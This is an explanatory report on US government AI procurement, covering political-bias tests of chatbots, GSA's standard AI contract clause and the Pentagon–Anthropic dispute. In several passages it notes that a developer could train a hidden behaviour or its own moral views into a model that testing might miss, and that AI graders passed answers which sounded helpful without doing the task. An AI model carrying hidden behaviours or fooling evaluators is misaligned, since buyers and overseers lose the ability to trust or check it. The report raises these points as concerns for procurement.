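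Both companies rely on AI graders, which can misjudge answers or have a political slant. When GPT-5 rechecked some of Anthropic's results, it sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labeled neutral news articles as left-leaning. Still, GPT-5 and Claude agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time in Anthropic's test, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise.

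Grok shows how much the choice of test matters:

| Test | Result for Grok |
|---|---|
| Political Compass (Brookings) | Clear shift to the right |
| Pew quiz (Brookings) | "Establishment liberal" |
| Prompt pairs (Anthropic) | 96% even-handed |
| Arguments given (Schaul) | More left-leaning than right-leaning, on average |
| Swedish issues (Chalmers University of Technology) | Outlier on migration, crime and gender |
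| Forced choice of candidate (Bot Mutiny) | Republican in 92% of answers |

Some of this variation is probably real change, because the versions of Grok differ. But the two quiz results come from the same study, and a vendor would have many scores to choose from when reporting to an agency.

Prompt pairs are also a poor check on truth-seeking, because a model that argues equally well for a true claim and a false one gets a perfect score. Anthropic tested only single replies, mostly about American politics, and OpenAI left out answers that rely on web search. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applies Anthropic's scoring method and reports that a model's neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt, which matters for an agency that serves the public in Spanish as well as English.

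None of these tests looks much like government work. An agency might use an LLM to summarize thousands of public comments on a proposed regulation, and a slanted model could leave out one side's best arguments without the agency noticing. The agency could check for this by giving the model a balanced set of comments and counting how many of each side's arguments appear in the summary. It would probably learn more from this than from a vendor's score on abortion essays.

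### Objections and replies

Critics most often complain that the requirement is vague. The Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall, one of the researchers behind the public ratings, wrote in freesystems' *AI’s Political Architecture* that the administration had not explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid censorship. OMB has since listed the documents for agencies to request, but it still hasn't defined bias. GSA's standard contract clause restates the principles in softer terms, but Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still worries that "ideological" could become code for content officials dislike (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

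The Pentagon has tried to be more exact. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, to serve as a primary criterion for purchases. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* includes the objection that objectivity is hard to define when a model assesses an enemy's intentions. On 20 October, the Pentagon's contracting office issued guidance that relies on documents instead. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes three templates that buyers can adapt, although compliance with the principles is mandatory.

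Some vagueness may be better than a precise federal standard. Officials would have to write down the neutral answer on issues such as abortion, and a later administration could rewrite it. Trump told OMB to avoid "over-prescription" and leave vendors room to comply in different ways.

A more serious objection is that the government is using its money to influence what AI models tell everyone. The administration replies that it is only choosing what to buy. Trump wrote in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work "in the private marketplace". This reply is strong for a model that an agency uses for its own work, since the government can decide what its own tools should do, but weaker if a vendor has to change the product it sells to everyone else. In 2013, the Supreme Court held that the government could not use funding conditions to control a recipient's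 speech outside the funded program. Vendors can often avoid the problem by giving agencies a separate system prompt, but retraining a shared model would affect all its users.

Vendors might also censor themselves without being told to. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* presents Anthropic's neutrality work as an adjustment to political demands. The timing makes this less convincing, because Anthropic says it has trained models on such traits since early 2024. Brookings found no meaningful move to the right among mainstream chatbots other than Grok, and the Post still found left-leaning answers eleven months after the order. Either vendors haven't censored themselves much or the tests can't detect it. The results also suggest that the order hasn't achieved much of what Trump wanted.

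Defenders can also say that the duty is mainly one of disclosure. The law firm Crowell & Moring says in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that OMB does not prohibit any particular LLM and only requires information about how vendors build, train and modify their models. That fairly describes most of M-26-04, but not the Energy Department's clause, under which a vendor that has disclosed everything can still lose payment because its model favors one side.

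### Has any agency ended a contract over this?

The government has apparently not penalized any company for selling it a model that isn't truth-seeking. Kratsios told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for doing so were "pretty harsh", but Hickok wrote in March 2026 that the administration had yet to impose any. No termination on this ground appears to have become public since then. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic arose from a different dispute, over "all lawful uses".

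Grok would have been an obvious test of the requirement. A coalition that includes Hickok's organization warned OMB that Grok had produced claims of "white genocide" in South Africa and talking points from Holocaust denial. If the versions sold to agencies do the same, that is a problem of truth-seeking as much as neutrality. The administration kept expanding its use of Grok. Hickok also criticized OMB for letting existing contracts avoid the requirement, though this matters less as those contracts expire. The new OneGov deals with OpenAI and Anthropic came after M-26-04, so any orders agencies place under them should include the terms it requires.

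The lack of terminations is weak evidence that every model complies. To end a contract for default, an agency would have to prove that the vendor breached a standard with no passing score, and under M-26-04 the vendor would first have to refuse to fix the breach. An agency that dislikes a model's politics can more easily end the contract for the government's convenience or let it expire, because neither requires proof of bias.

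## What does the government's standard AI contract clause require?

OMB told agencies what their AI contracts should achieve but left most of the wording to them. GSA has now written a standard clause for the government-wide contracts it runs. The clause covers who owns the data, how much foreign technology a product can contain, and what happens when a developer changes its model.

GSA published three versions of the clause in 2026. The first would have barred vendors from using their own policies to refuse a lawful request. The version in force since 19 October is much milder, but a company that sells a product built on someone else's model still takes on duties it may struggle to meet.

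### From draft to deviation

The clause is number 552.239-7001 in the GSAR, GSA's supplement to the FAR. GSA released the first draft on 6 March and planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts with thousands of companies. An alert from the law firm Sheppard Mullin, *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*, said that GSA skipped the usual rulemaking process and gave companies only two weeks to comment. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported that after an outcry, GSA postponed the clause and extended the comment deadline to 3 April.

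GSA published a heavily revised draft on 17 June, this time in the Federal Register, with comments due by 3 August. The notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), left GSA free to issue a class deviation, start formal rulemaking, or do both. GSA chose the deviation first. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA put the text into a memo on 28 September. Contracting officers could use it immediately, had to use it in new contracts from 19 October, and can decide whether to add it to existing ones.

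GSA set the matching update to the Schedule for 6 November. *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) describes a 60-day window for Schedule contractors to accept such a change. On that timetable, many would not come under the clause until around the start of 2027.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | In force since October |
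|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and products covered | GSA contracts for "AI capabilities" | Contracts where an LLM processes government data, except for minor features | Purchases where an LLM is a material feature; contractors' internal tools are exempt |
| Government's right to use the model | Any lawful government purpose | Narrower license | Clause overrides conflicting vendor terms; government can suspend use at any time |
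| Vendor's power to refuse or restrict uses | No refusals based on vendor policy | GSA drops the refusal ban | No reported return of the ban |
| Data ownership and training | Government owns inputs, outputs and custom work; vendor can't train on them | Same, with protection for the vendor's existing material | More protection for existing material; hosting and support firms get only the access they need |
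| American and foreign AI | American only, including components | "Maximize the use of" American models; screening for foreign control | Foreign-control requirements remain |
| Open-source components | No exception | Duties could reach publishers of open models | Foreign-control terms need not pass down to fully open models or open-source components |
| Unbiased AI Principles | "Commercial efforts" to comply | Still included | "Reasonable efforts" at factual, objective answers |
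| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours, then daily updates | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours for material violations of the clause |
| Notice of model changes | Seven days after identifying a harmful change; 15 or 30 days to test a successor | Notice duties remain | Same periods, with a separate rule if another company retires the model |
| Subcontractors and model makers | Seller answers for every AI provider | Duties pass down to four types of company | Duties pass down to firms that handle government data; seller makes "best efforts" to vet them |

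### The right to use a model, and to refuse

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. It would also have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the "discretionary policies" of the seller or the model's developer. For example, an agency could have used a model to track people's movements, where legal, even if the developer prohibited that use. *GSA's New AI Clause*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, argued that GSA was turning what the Pentagon had demanded of Anthropic into a standard term for every vendor.

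GSA specified that the ban did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer that had trained its model to refuse certain requests could therefore have kept those refusals, while a developer that relied on filters, system prompts or a written usage policy would have lost its restrictions. The parties to an individual order could also agree to change the whole section containing the license and the ban, but they could not negotiate away the requirements on American AI or political neutrality in the same way.

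Baker Botts objected that the ban conflicted with the duty to be truthful, because developers often make models refuse questions they can't answer reliably. The objection is fair for a filter that blocks drug dosage questions, for example, but weaker for a model that responds that it doesn't know, since that is hardly a refusal based on company policy.

*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that GSA dropped the refusal ban and narrowed the license in June. Neither Will's article nor the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the ban came back in September. The clause still overrides a vendor's terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button, but only where they conflict with it. Most of a developer's usage policy therefore probably still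 applies now that the refusal ban is gone.

### Foreign and open models

GSA's March draft prohibited foreign AI systems, including "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". This went much further than OMB's preference for American AI. A product with one French translation component would have broken GSA's rule even if its main model came from OpenAI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a think tank's comment on the draft, warned that the clause would undermine Trump's own AI policy objectives.

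The June draft returned to OMB's wording, "maximize the use of", and replaced the flat prohibition with criteria. These concerned US control, whether a foreign government could compel the company to act, and incidental foreign or open-source components (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed this approach but called the duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable.

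Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer may not know that a contractor is using it for the government and has no reason to sign anything. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported Nvidia's warning that the draft would in effect exclude open models from government contracts. Nvidia cited a July letter defending open-weight models, which it had signed with more than 230 companies, including Meta, Google and OpenAI. The signatories argued that such models help customers avoid depending on one supplier, which is also one of OMB's goals.

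GSA accepted part of this and created an exception for open-source software components and "fully open" models, whose makers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data. Sellers don't have to pass the foreign-control terms down for these components and models. The exception doesn't cover models with public weights but private training data, which include most of the best-known open models, such as Meta's Llama family and the leading Chinese ones. GSA may have reasoned that a buyer can inspect how a fully open model was trained, but can learn little from weights alone about whether someone trained in a hidden behavior.

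The exception may matter less than it seems. GSA now defines a subcontractor as a firm that handles government data in connection with the contract. A company that publishes a model's weights and never handles the data doesn't fit that definition, so the seller may have no one to pass the terms down to. The seller would still have to meet GSA's foreign-control requirements, which would be hard if it built its product on a Chinese open-weight model.

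### Government data

Every version of the clause defines government data to include what an agency types into a model and what the model produces. The March draft gave the government ownership of that data and of any custom version of the model made for the agency. A vendor couldn't use the data to train models for other customers or to guide its advertising and sales. Its staff could look at the data only when strictly necessary, and had to leave a log that the government could see.

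Vendors worried that they would lose rights to their own material. For example, a legal publisher's chatbot might quote the publisher's commentary in an answer that the government then owned. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA added protection in June for "Background Data" that a company already had. Wiley reports that GSA widened the protection in September to cover reference materials and knowledge bases developed independently of the contract.

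Usage records were harder to classify. The March draft let vendors keep technical data such as token counts, provided that the data contained no "government usage context", a term GSA left undefined. At GSA's listening session in July, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, proposed a test. She would ask whether the information exists because the government used the model, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could learn this by combining records that individually reveal nothing. GSA adopted nearly the same test. If an agency suddenly sent thousands of prompts about one drug company, no single timestamp would reveal much, but the logs together could expose an investigation before the agency announced it.

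When a contract ends, the vendor must delete the government's data and custom work, and document the deletion. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) quotes the clause as including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches". Otherwise, a vendor could delete an agency's files but keep a model trained on them.

### Who answers for someone else's model

Many agencies buy AI from a reseller or a software company that has licensed a model from its developer. GSA's March draft made the seller responsible for the developer's compliance, whether or not the developer was a subcontractor. The June draft named four supply-chain roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider) and required sellers to pass duties down by contract to the companies in those roles, a practice known as flowdown.

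Companies objected to this on behalf of both contractors and developers. Palantir, which sells a platform that can run other companies' models, called it "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold a platform provider to the rules for models it doesn't control. Nvidia objected to duties on developers that might never see government data. The BSA, a software industry group, pointed out that a contractor often can't "flow up" requirements to the developer of an LLM. A small reseller, for example, is unlikely to persuade Google to change its standard terms. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members account for a significant share of sales through GSA contracts according to its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), likewise argued that contractors can answer only for matters within their control.

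Palantir's argument goes too far because it would leave nobody responsible to the government, which has no contract with the developer. Palantir also chooses which models to offer. BSA's point about bargaining power is harder to answer, since a reseller that can't get the developer's agreement may have to stop selling the only product an agency wants.

In September, GSA moved toward Nvidia's position that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Flowdown now applies only to subcontractors that handle government data and work on the design, development, deployment or operation of the LLM. The seller must use "best efforts" to carry out due diligence on them. It can show compliance through flowdown terms, written statements from subcontractors and records of its checks. Will presents "best efforts" as a tougher standard than the June draft's plain due diligence. The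 new standard could also help sellers, because a seller that investigated carefully and was deceived can argue that it did what GSA asked.

### An example: the model changes mid-contract

Suppose a reseller sells the Labor Department a tool that summarizes letters from the public. The tool sends each letter to a model that another company developed and hosts. Halfway through the contract, the developer announces that it will retire the model and offers a successor.

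The LLM is a material feature of the tool and processes government data, so the clause applies. The developer handles the letters on its own servers, which makes it a subcontractor under GSA's definition. The reseller should therefore have put the relevant duties into its agreement with the developer before the sale. The developer owes these duties to the reseller. Because the department has no contract with the developer, it would normally have to bring any complaint to the reseller.

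Because the developer controls the retirement here, Zava explains that the reseller must tell the department within five business days of receiving the news and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. A stricter rule would apply if the reseller itself had chosen to replace the model. It would first have to make reasonable efforts to let the department use the old and new models side by side. The department would get at least 30 days for a major version or 15 for a minor one.

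How long the customer has to test a replacement depends on how much notice the developer gives. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic gave 61 days' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reseller that took its full five business days to pass on the notice would have left its customer a reasonable 54 days. If the developer had given three weeks' notice, the department would have had about two weeks, and the reseller would still have met its duty to give notice.

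Next, the department needs to find out whether the new model works well. The reseller has seven days from when it identifies a material change to report it, if the change increases bias, weakens safeguards, or makes the output less truthful or useful. A reseller that never tests the new model may therefore never have anything to report. The department is better protected by its right to run its own automated tests on the tool as its staff use it. The reseller must make best efforts to provide the means for this. The department would benefit from having a set of old letters and good summaries ready, because two weeks is a short time to build a test from nothing.

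If the new model starts leaving complaints out of its summaries, the department can suspend the tool. It could also end the order for cause if the reseller has breached the order's terms. The reseller would then be liable for the cost of removing the tool, up to 25% of the order's value, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. It could recover that money from the developer only if their own agreement allows it.

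The department may own its customization of the old model, but it can't run the customized version if the developer has shut down the underlying model. A reseller running an open-weight model on its own servers would avoid the problem, because the developer couldn't take the old version away.

The clause can also help the department trace the cause of a bad summary. The reseller must provide records of details such as which sources the tool retrieved and which model handled a request, to the extent the system keeps them. GSA warns that such a record is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

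### What still worried people in October

GSA kept the right to test models for bias but removed most references to the Unbiased AI Principles. Vendors must now make reasonable efforts to have the LLM answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, EPIC, the civil rights group Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology had jointly criticized the earlier requirements. Tillipman told Will that the changes showed how unworkable the principles were "both technically and contractually". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still interpret "reasonable efforts" broadly, giving them some room to "force the hand of a vendor", though less than in the earlier drafts.

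But the principles remain in Trump's order and OMB's instructions, so rewriting the clause doesn't free agencies from applying them. An agency that orders an LLM through GSA may need to add its own terms, as the Energy Department has done for its contracts. Vendors could then face a different neutrality clause from each agency, which a standard clause is meant to prevent.

Government officials can also choose what to test for, including "unsolicited ideological content", the phrase that worried Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) asked GSA to disclose its benchmarks, but the March draft didn't require the government to do so. Secrecy stops vendors from training their models to pass a particular test, but a vendor that fails a secret test on "ideological content" can't easily tell what it did wrong or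 argue that the test was unfair.

One change disadvantages vendors by letting the government suspend a model at any time. In the June draft, the government could suspend a model until the vendor had fixed its performance problems, but GSA has removed the wording that tied suspension to performance. The government would have to settle the contractor's costs if it ended the contract for convenience, but whether it must keep paying for a suspended model would depend on the rest of the order.

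The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a group of technology companies, saw many improvements but said several parts could still keep companies out of the federal market. Palantir, which had asked GSA to withdraw the clause, did not respond to Will's request for comment.

### What formal rulemaking could change

GSA has promised to follow the deviation with a formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, but has set no dates. In that rulemaking, it would have to respond to significant objections and explain its choices, which it has not had to do in the same way for the deviation. Companies are likely to seek changes most strongly to the terms on open-weight models and the open-ended right to suspend. Small businesses could ask for lighter duties or more time, and civil liberties groups could ask GSA to define or delete the phrase "unsolicited ideological content".

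GSA could also tighten the clause. The deviation doesn't prevent it from proposing the March license or the refusal ban again, although it would have to explain why it had changed its position twice. It has much less freedom to change the terms on neutrality and on training with government data, because Trump's order and OMB's memoranda require terms on both.

Palantir's most basic objection, that GSA has no independent authority to make a government-wide rule, will probably return as well. The objection is weak against terms in contracts that GSA negotiates, since a buyer can normally decide what to ask for. It would be stronger if GSA tried to impose the clause on contracts that other agencies negotiate, because that would ordinarily require a change to the FAR.

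A new regulation would not automatically change existing contracts. A vendor that accepts the clause this winter will keep the current version until the contract ends or the two sides modify it, even if GSA adopts better terms for everyone else.

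## Why did the Pentagon and Anthropic fall out?

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for anything the law allows. Anthropic agreed to nearly all uses but refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A customer who can't agree on terms with a supplier usually just buys from someone else. Here, Trump also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

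Most of the facts are undisputed. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set them out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which she ruled mostly for Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and main negotiator, has told parts of the story rather differently.

### The contracts of 2025

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling. But Anthropic had a head start on classified networks. Michael later admitted that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

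Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits, since it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model it had delivered. After vetting the company for 18 months, the Pentagon gave it a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in force.

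Michael says he was shocked when he took over the AI portfolio and read the contracts. In a podcast interview transcribed in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), he described "25 pages of restrictions", including bans on using AI for battlefield management or missile defense. The two accounts may describe different stages, because Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks that followed.

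### The negotiations

Those talks began in the autumn of 2025 and were about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses".

The most damaging exchange apparently took place at a meeting on 4 December. Michael says he asked what would happen if a Chinese hypersonic missile were two minutes from its target, and that Anthropic answered "call me". He also says Anthropic denies this. In a court declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael recast this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

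If Michael's account is accurate, Anthropic gave a bad answer to a fair question, because a missile attack leaves no time to phone for permission. But he also says that when he asked about a drone swarm attacking a base, Anthropic's people thought they "could work on that", which suggests that the two sides could have written defensive uses into the contract in advance.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the negotiating demand official policy. His AI strategy required "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services, according to Defense One (2026). Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy* gives the deadline as 180 days. Under the strategy, exempting Anthropic would have meant making an exception to a department-wide rule.

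Amodei and Michael kept exchanging drafts. The emails became public about four months after the break. Constantin (2026) concluded from them in *Anthropic* that the fight was over who decides how the military uses AI. On 15 January Amodei wrote that his proposals came from knowledge of how the models behave, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Lin describes the private talks as respectful throughout.

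The tone was much worse in public. Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses in democracies. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In February a senior official told Axios that the administration would "make sure they pay a price for forcing our hand like this", as quoted in Scientific American.

Another grievance concerned a military operation in which the Pentagon had used Claude. An Anthropic executive brought up the operation with a software vendor, and Michael took this as questioning whether the use was proper. Anthropic denies it was expressing disapproval. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

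### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because Claude could hardly be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

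The Pentagon sent its "best and final offer" on Wednesday night, according to a CBS News report cited by Common Dreams. Anthropic said the new wording "made virtually no progress", according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026). A spokesperson complained of "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), whose title refers to Michael's response. The argument was partly over whether the offer protected the two limits or only appeared to, so its text would settle much of the dispute.

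On Thursday, Amodei (2026) publicly refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier without disrupting operations.

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and directed every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately. Agencies like the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He didn't issue an executive order, but agencies began to obey the post within hours.

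A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this ban would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the Army from using Claude for its payroll. It would also have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which sell to the military and supply much of Anthropic's computing power.

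Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on Monday, 2 March, after Hegseth's post, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. The designation was much narrower than the post, and excluded Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter the same day.

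Lin found that email hard to reconcile with a memo calling Anthropic a hostile party. Michael's podcast interview suggests he may have negotiated for so long because he needed time to bring in other vendors. That explains why he kept talking in January better than it explains why he was close to a deal in March.

Also on 4 March, The Information published an internal memo in which Amodei called the safety terms in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater". The government later cited the memo in court, but Hegseth had signed the designation the day before the memo was published.

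### The Pentagon's argument

*A private supplier must not decide how the military acts.* Michael compares AI suppliers to Boeing, which sells the Air Force planes but doesn't get to say where they fly. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a pro-Trump think tank, argues that decisions about war belong to officials accountable to the president and the public. It adds that a vendor who can withhold technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk, even if the vendor intends no sabotage.

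Amodei agrees that the Pentagon makes military decisions. His best reply is that refusing to sell something isn't giving orders. This argument is strong when there are other sellers, but when only one model is in use on classified networks, a refusal comes much closer to a veto. The Pentagon had made itself dependent on one model, and Amodei offered to keep supplying Claude until it had an alternative.

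The aircraft comparison also works better against Anthropic's limit on surveillance than against its limit on autonomous weapons. Boeing does tell the Air Force how fast a plane can safely fly, and nobody considers that interference. The limit on autonomous weapons is mostly a warning of this kind, whereas the limit on surveillance reflects a worry that Claude would do the job too well.

*The law already sets limits.* Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's limits would not block anything the Pentagon wants to do. The Pentagon could answer that even a redundant clause would be a burden, because "mass" and "autonomous" are vague and an officer would have to check the contract as well as the law before acting.

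But the premise is only partly true. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires testing and human judgment but does not ban such weapons, and the department can rewrite it because it is the department's own policy. Some of the surveillance Amodei objected to is legal.

*Conditions are dangerous in an emergency.* The missile story illustrates this argument, which is strong against having to ask permission but weaker against the limit as Amodei wrote it. He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" in selecting and engaging targets. Michael's example included "a guy with a joystick", so Anthropic's limit may not have covered it. Still, warships already carry guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles on their own, and a commander needs to know beforehand whether using an LLM in such a system would breach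 a contract.

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. The government has since backed away from most of this. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, it conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Anthropic showed that it can't access or alter a model after delivery. Anthropic could still secretly train its own moral views into a future version. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, but those tests could miss a well-hidden behavior. It is reasonable to worry about this with every developer, including the ones that replaced Anthropic.

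### Anthropic's argument

*Today's models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.* Amodei argues that frontier models still make mistakes that could kill soldiers and civilians, and that they can't be relied on to exercise the judgment of trained troops. He says he offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and that it did not accept. He doesn't object to autonomous weapons in principle. He calls partially autonomous ones "vital" and says fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" to national defense.

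The Pentagon's best reply is that testing weapons is its job. It knows the alternatives, and an imperfect system may be better than a slow human crew. But Anthropic knows more about how Claude fails, and a customer would normally want to hear about failures from the manufacturer. The harder problem is who decides, as models improve, when they are reliable enough. Under a flat prohibition, Anthropic would decide. A contract could instead have required the model to pass a test that both sides had agreed on in advance.

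*The law hasn't caught up with AI surveillance.* Amodei's example is that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record may reveal little, and until recently nobody had the staff to piece together millions of them, but an LLM could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) supported Anthropic on this point in a court brief about the breadth of the Pentagon's data collection and the dangers of applying AI to it.

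Parnell's statement that mass surveillance is illegal doesn't answer this, because buying the data is legal. A better reply is that Congress should fix gaps in the law. If suppliers fill them by contract, Americans' privacy depends on which company won the bid, and a later contract could remove the protection without a vote. This is a good reason to want a statute, but a weaker one for Anthropic to take part in the meantime, because Congress may take a long time to act.

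Both sides largely agreed in principle that a company may choose what it sells. Hegseth said he had other vendors, and Amodei called it the Pentagon's "prerogative" to use them. The Pentagon could have let the contract lapse or ended it for convenience. The argument for respecting military authority supports either step, but it doesn't explain why the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs also had to stop using Claude.

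### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI agreed a deal with the Pentagon on the day Trump banned Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of the contract and says the deal has "more guardrails" than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. It lists the same two limits plus a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes", so the protection depends on the contract's details.

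| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's published terms | "Any lawful use" with nothing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if legal | No deliberate surveillance, including with purchased data | Allowed if legal |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Prohibited | Prohibited where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Allowed if legal |
| Developer's means of enforcement | Contract | Contract, OpenAI's own filters, cloud-only access and cleared staff | None specific to these uses |

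The surveillance terms in OpenAI's first version mostly restated existing law, which was what Anthropic had complained about. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The ban covers Amodei's main example and is in one way broader than Anthropic's limit, because it isn't restricted to *mass* surveillance. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

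The ban still has gaps. It covers only intentional surveillance, so it might not apply if an analyst collected Americans' data while looking for something else. Its opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", also leave some room for interpretation. But the protection is substantial, and the Pentagon agreed to it three days after banning Anthropic, which had asked for much the same thing, so the dispute can't have been only about surveillance.

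OpenAI's wording on weapons is much weaker than Anthropic's. It prohibits the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the contract doesn't require human control of a weapon unless one of those rules does. OpenAI says later changes in law or policy can't loosen the terms, because the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. The published extract supports this best for Directive 3000.09, which it cites by date. It supports it less clearly for surveillance, where it mostly cites statutes by name and "applicable" directives.

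OpenAI relies more on technical protections. It provides the model only through the cloud, where it runs its own filters, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. This argument is persuasive for a drone whose radio link the enemy is jamming, but less so for a system in which a model in a data center picks targets and sends them to weapons over a network. OpenAI can at least see some of what its model does in the data center, which Anthropic could not do with the models it delivered.

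Hegseth's January strategy required every AI contract to include the phrase "any lawful use," a rule that would cover Google and xAI. The phrase by itself protects neither limit. Under it, an agency could run Americans' purchased location data through Gemini, or build an autonomous weapon around Grok, provided the law and the Pentagon's own policies allowed it. Further protection would have to come from additional terms like OpenAI's or from the companies' technical safeguards. OpenAI says "several other frontier labs" generally share its red lines, which is somewhat reassuring, but an officer can't tell from that what a particular contract permits.

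### The effects of the ban

Several civilian agencies that had no dispute with Anthropic over weapons also acted quickly. GSA suspended Claude on its USAi platform the same Friday, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. State Department officials wrote that staff should cancel everything with Anthropic "and strip them out as a sub". Within a week, the Treasury had removed Claude, the National Nuclear Security Administration had issued stop-work orders, and the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access.

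Contractors had a harder time working out what to do. Many had built Claude into their products or used it to write software, and trade associations told the court that their members had "no clear guidance" on work that already contained Claude's output. One Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

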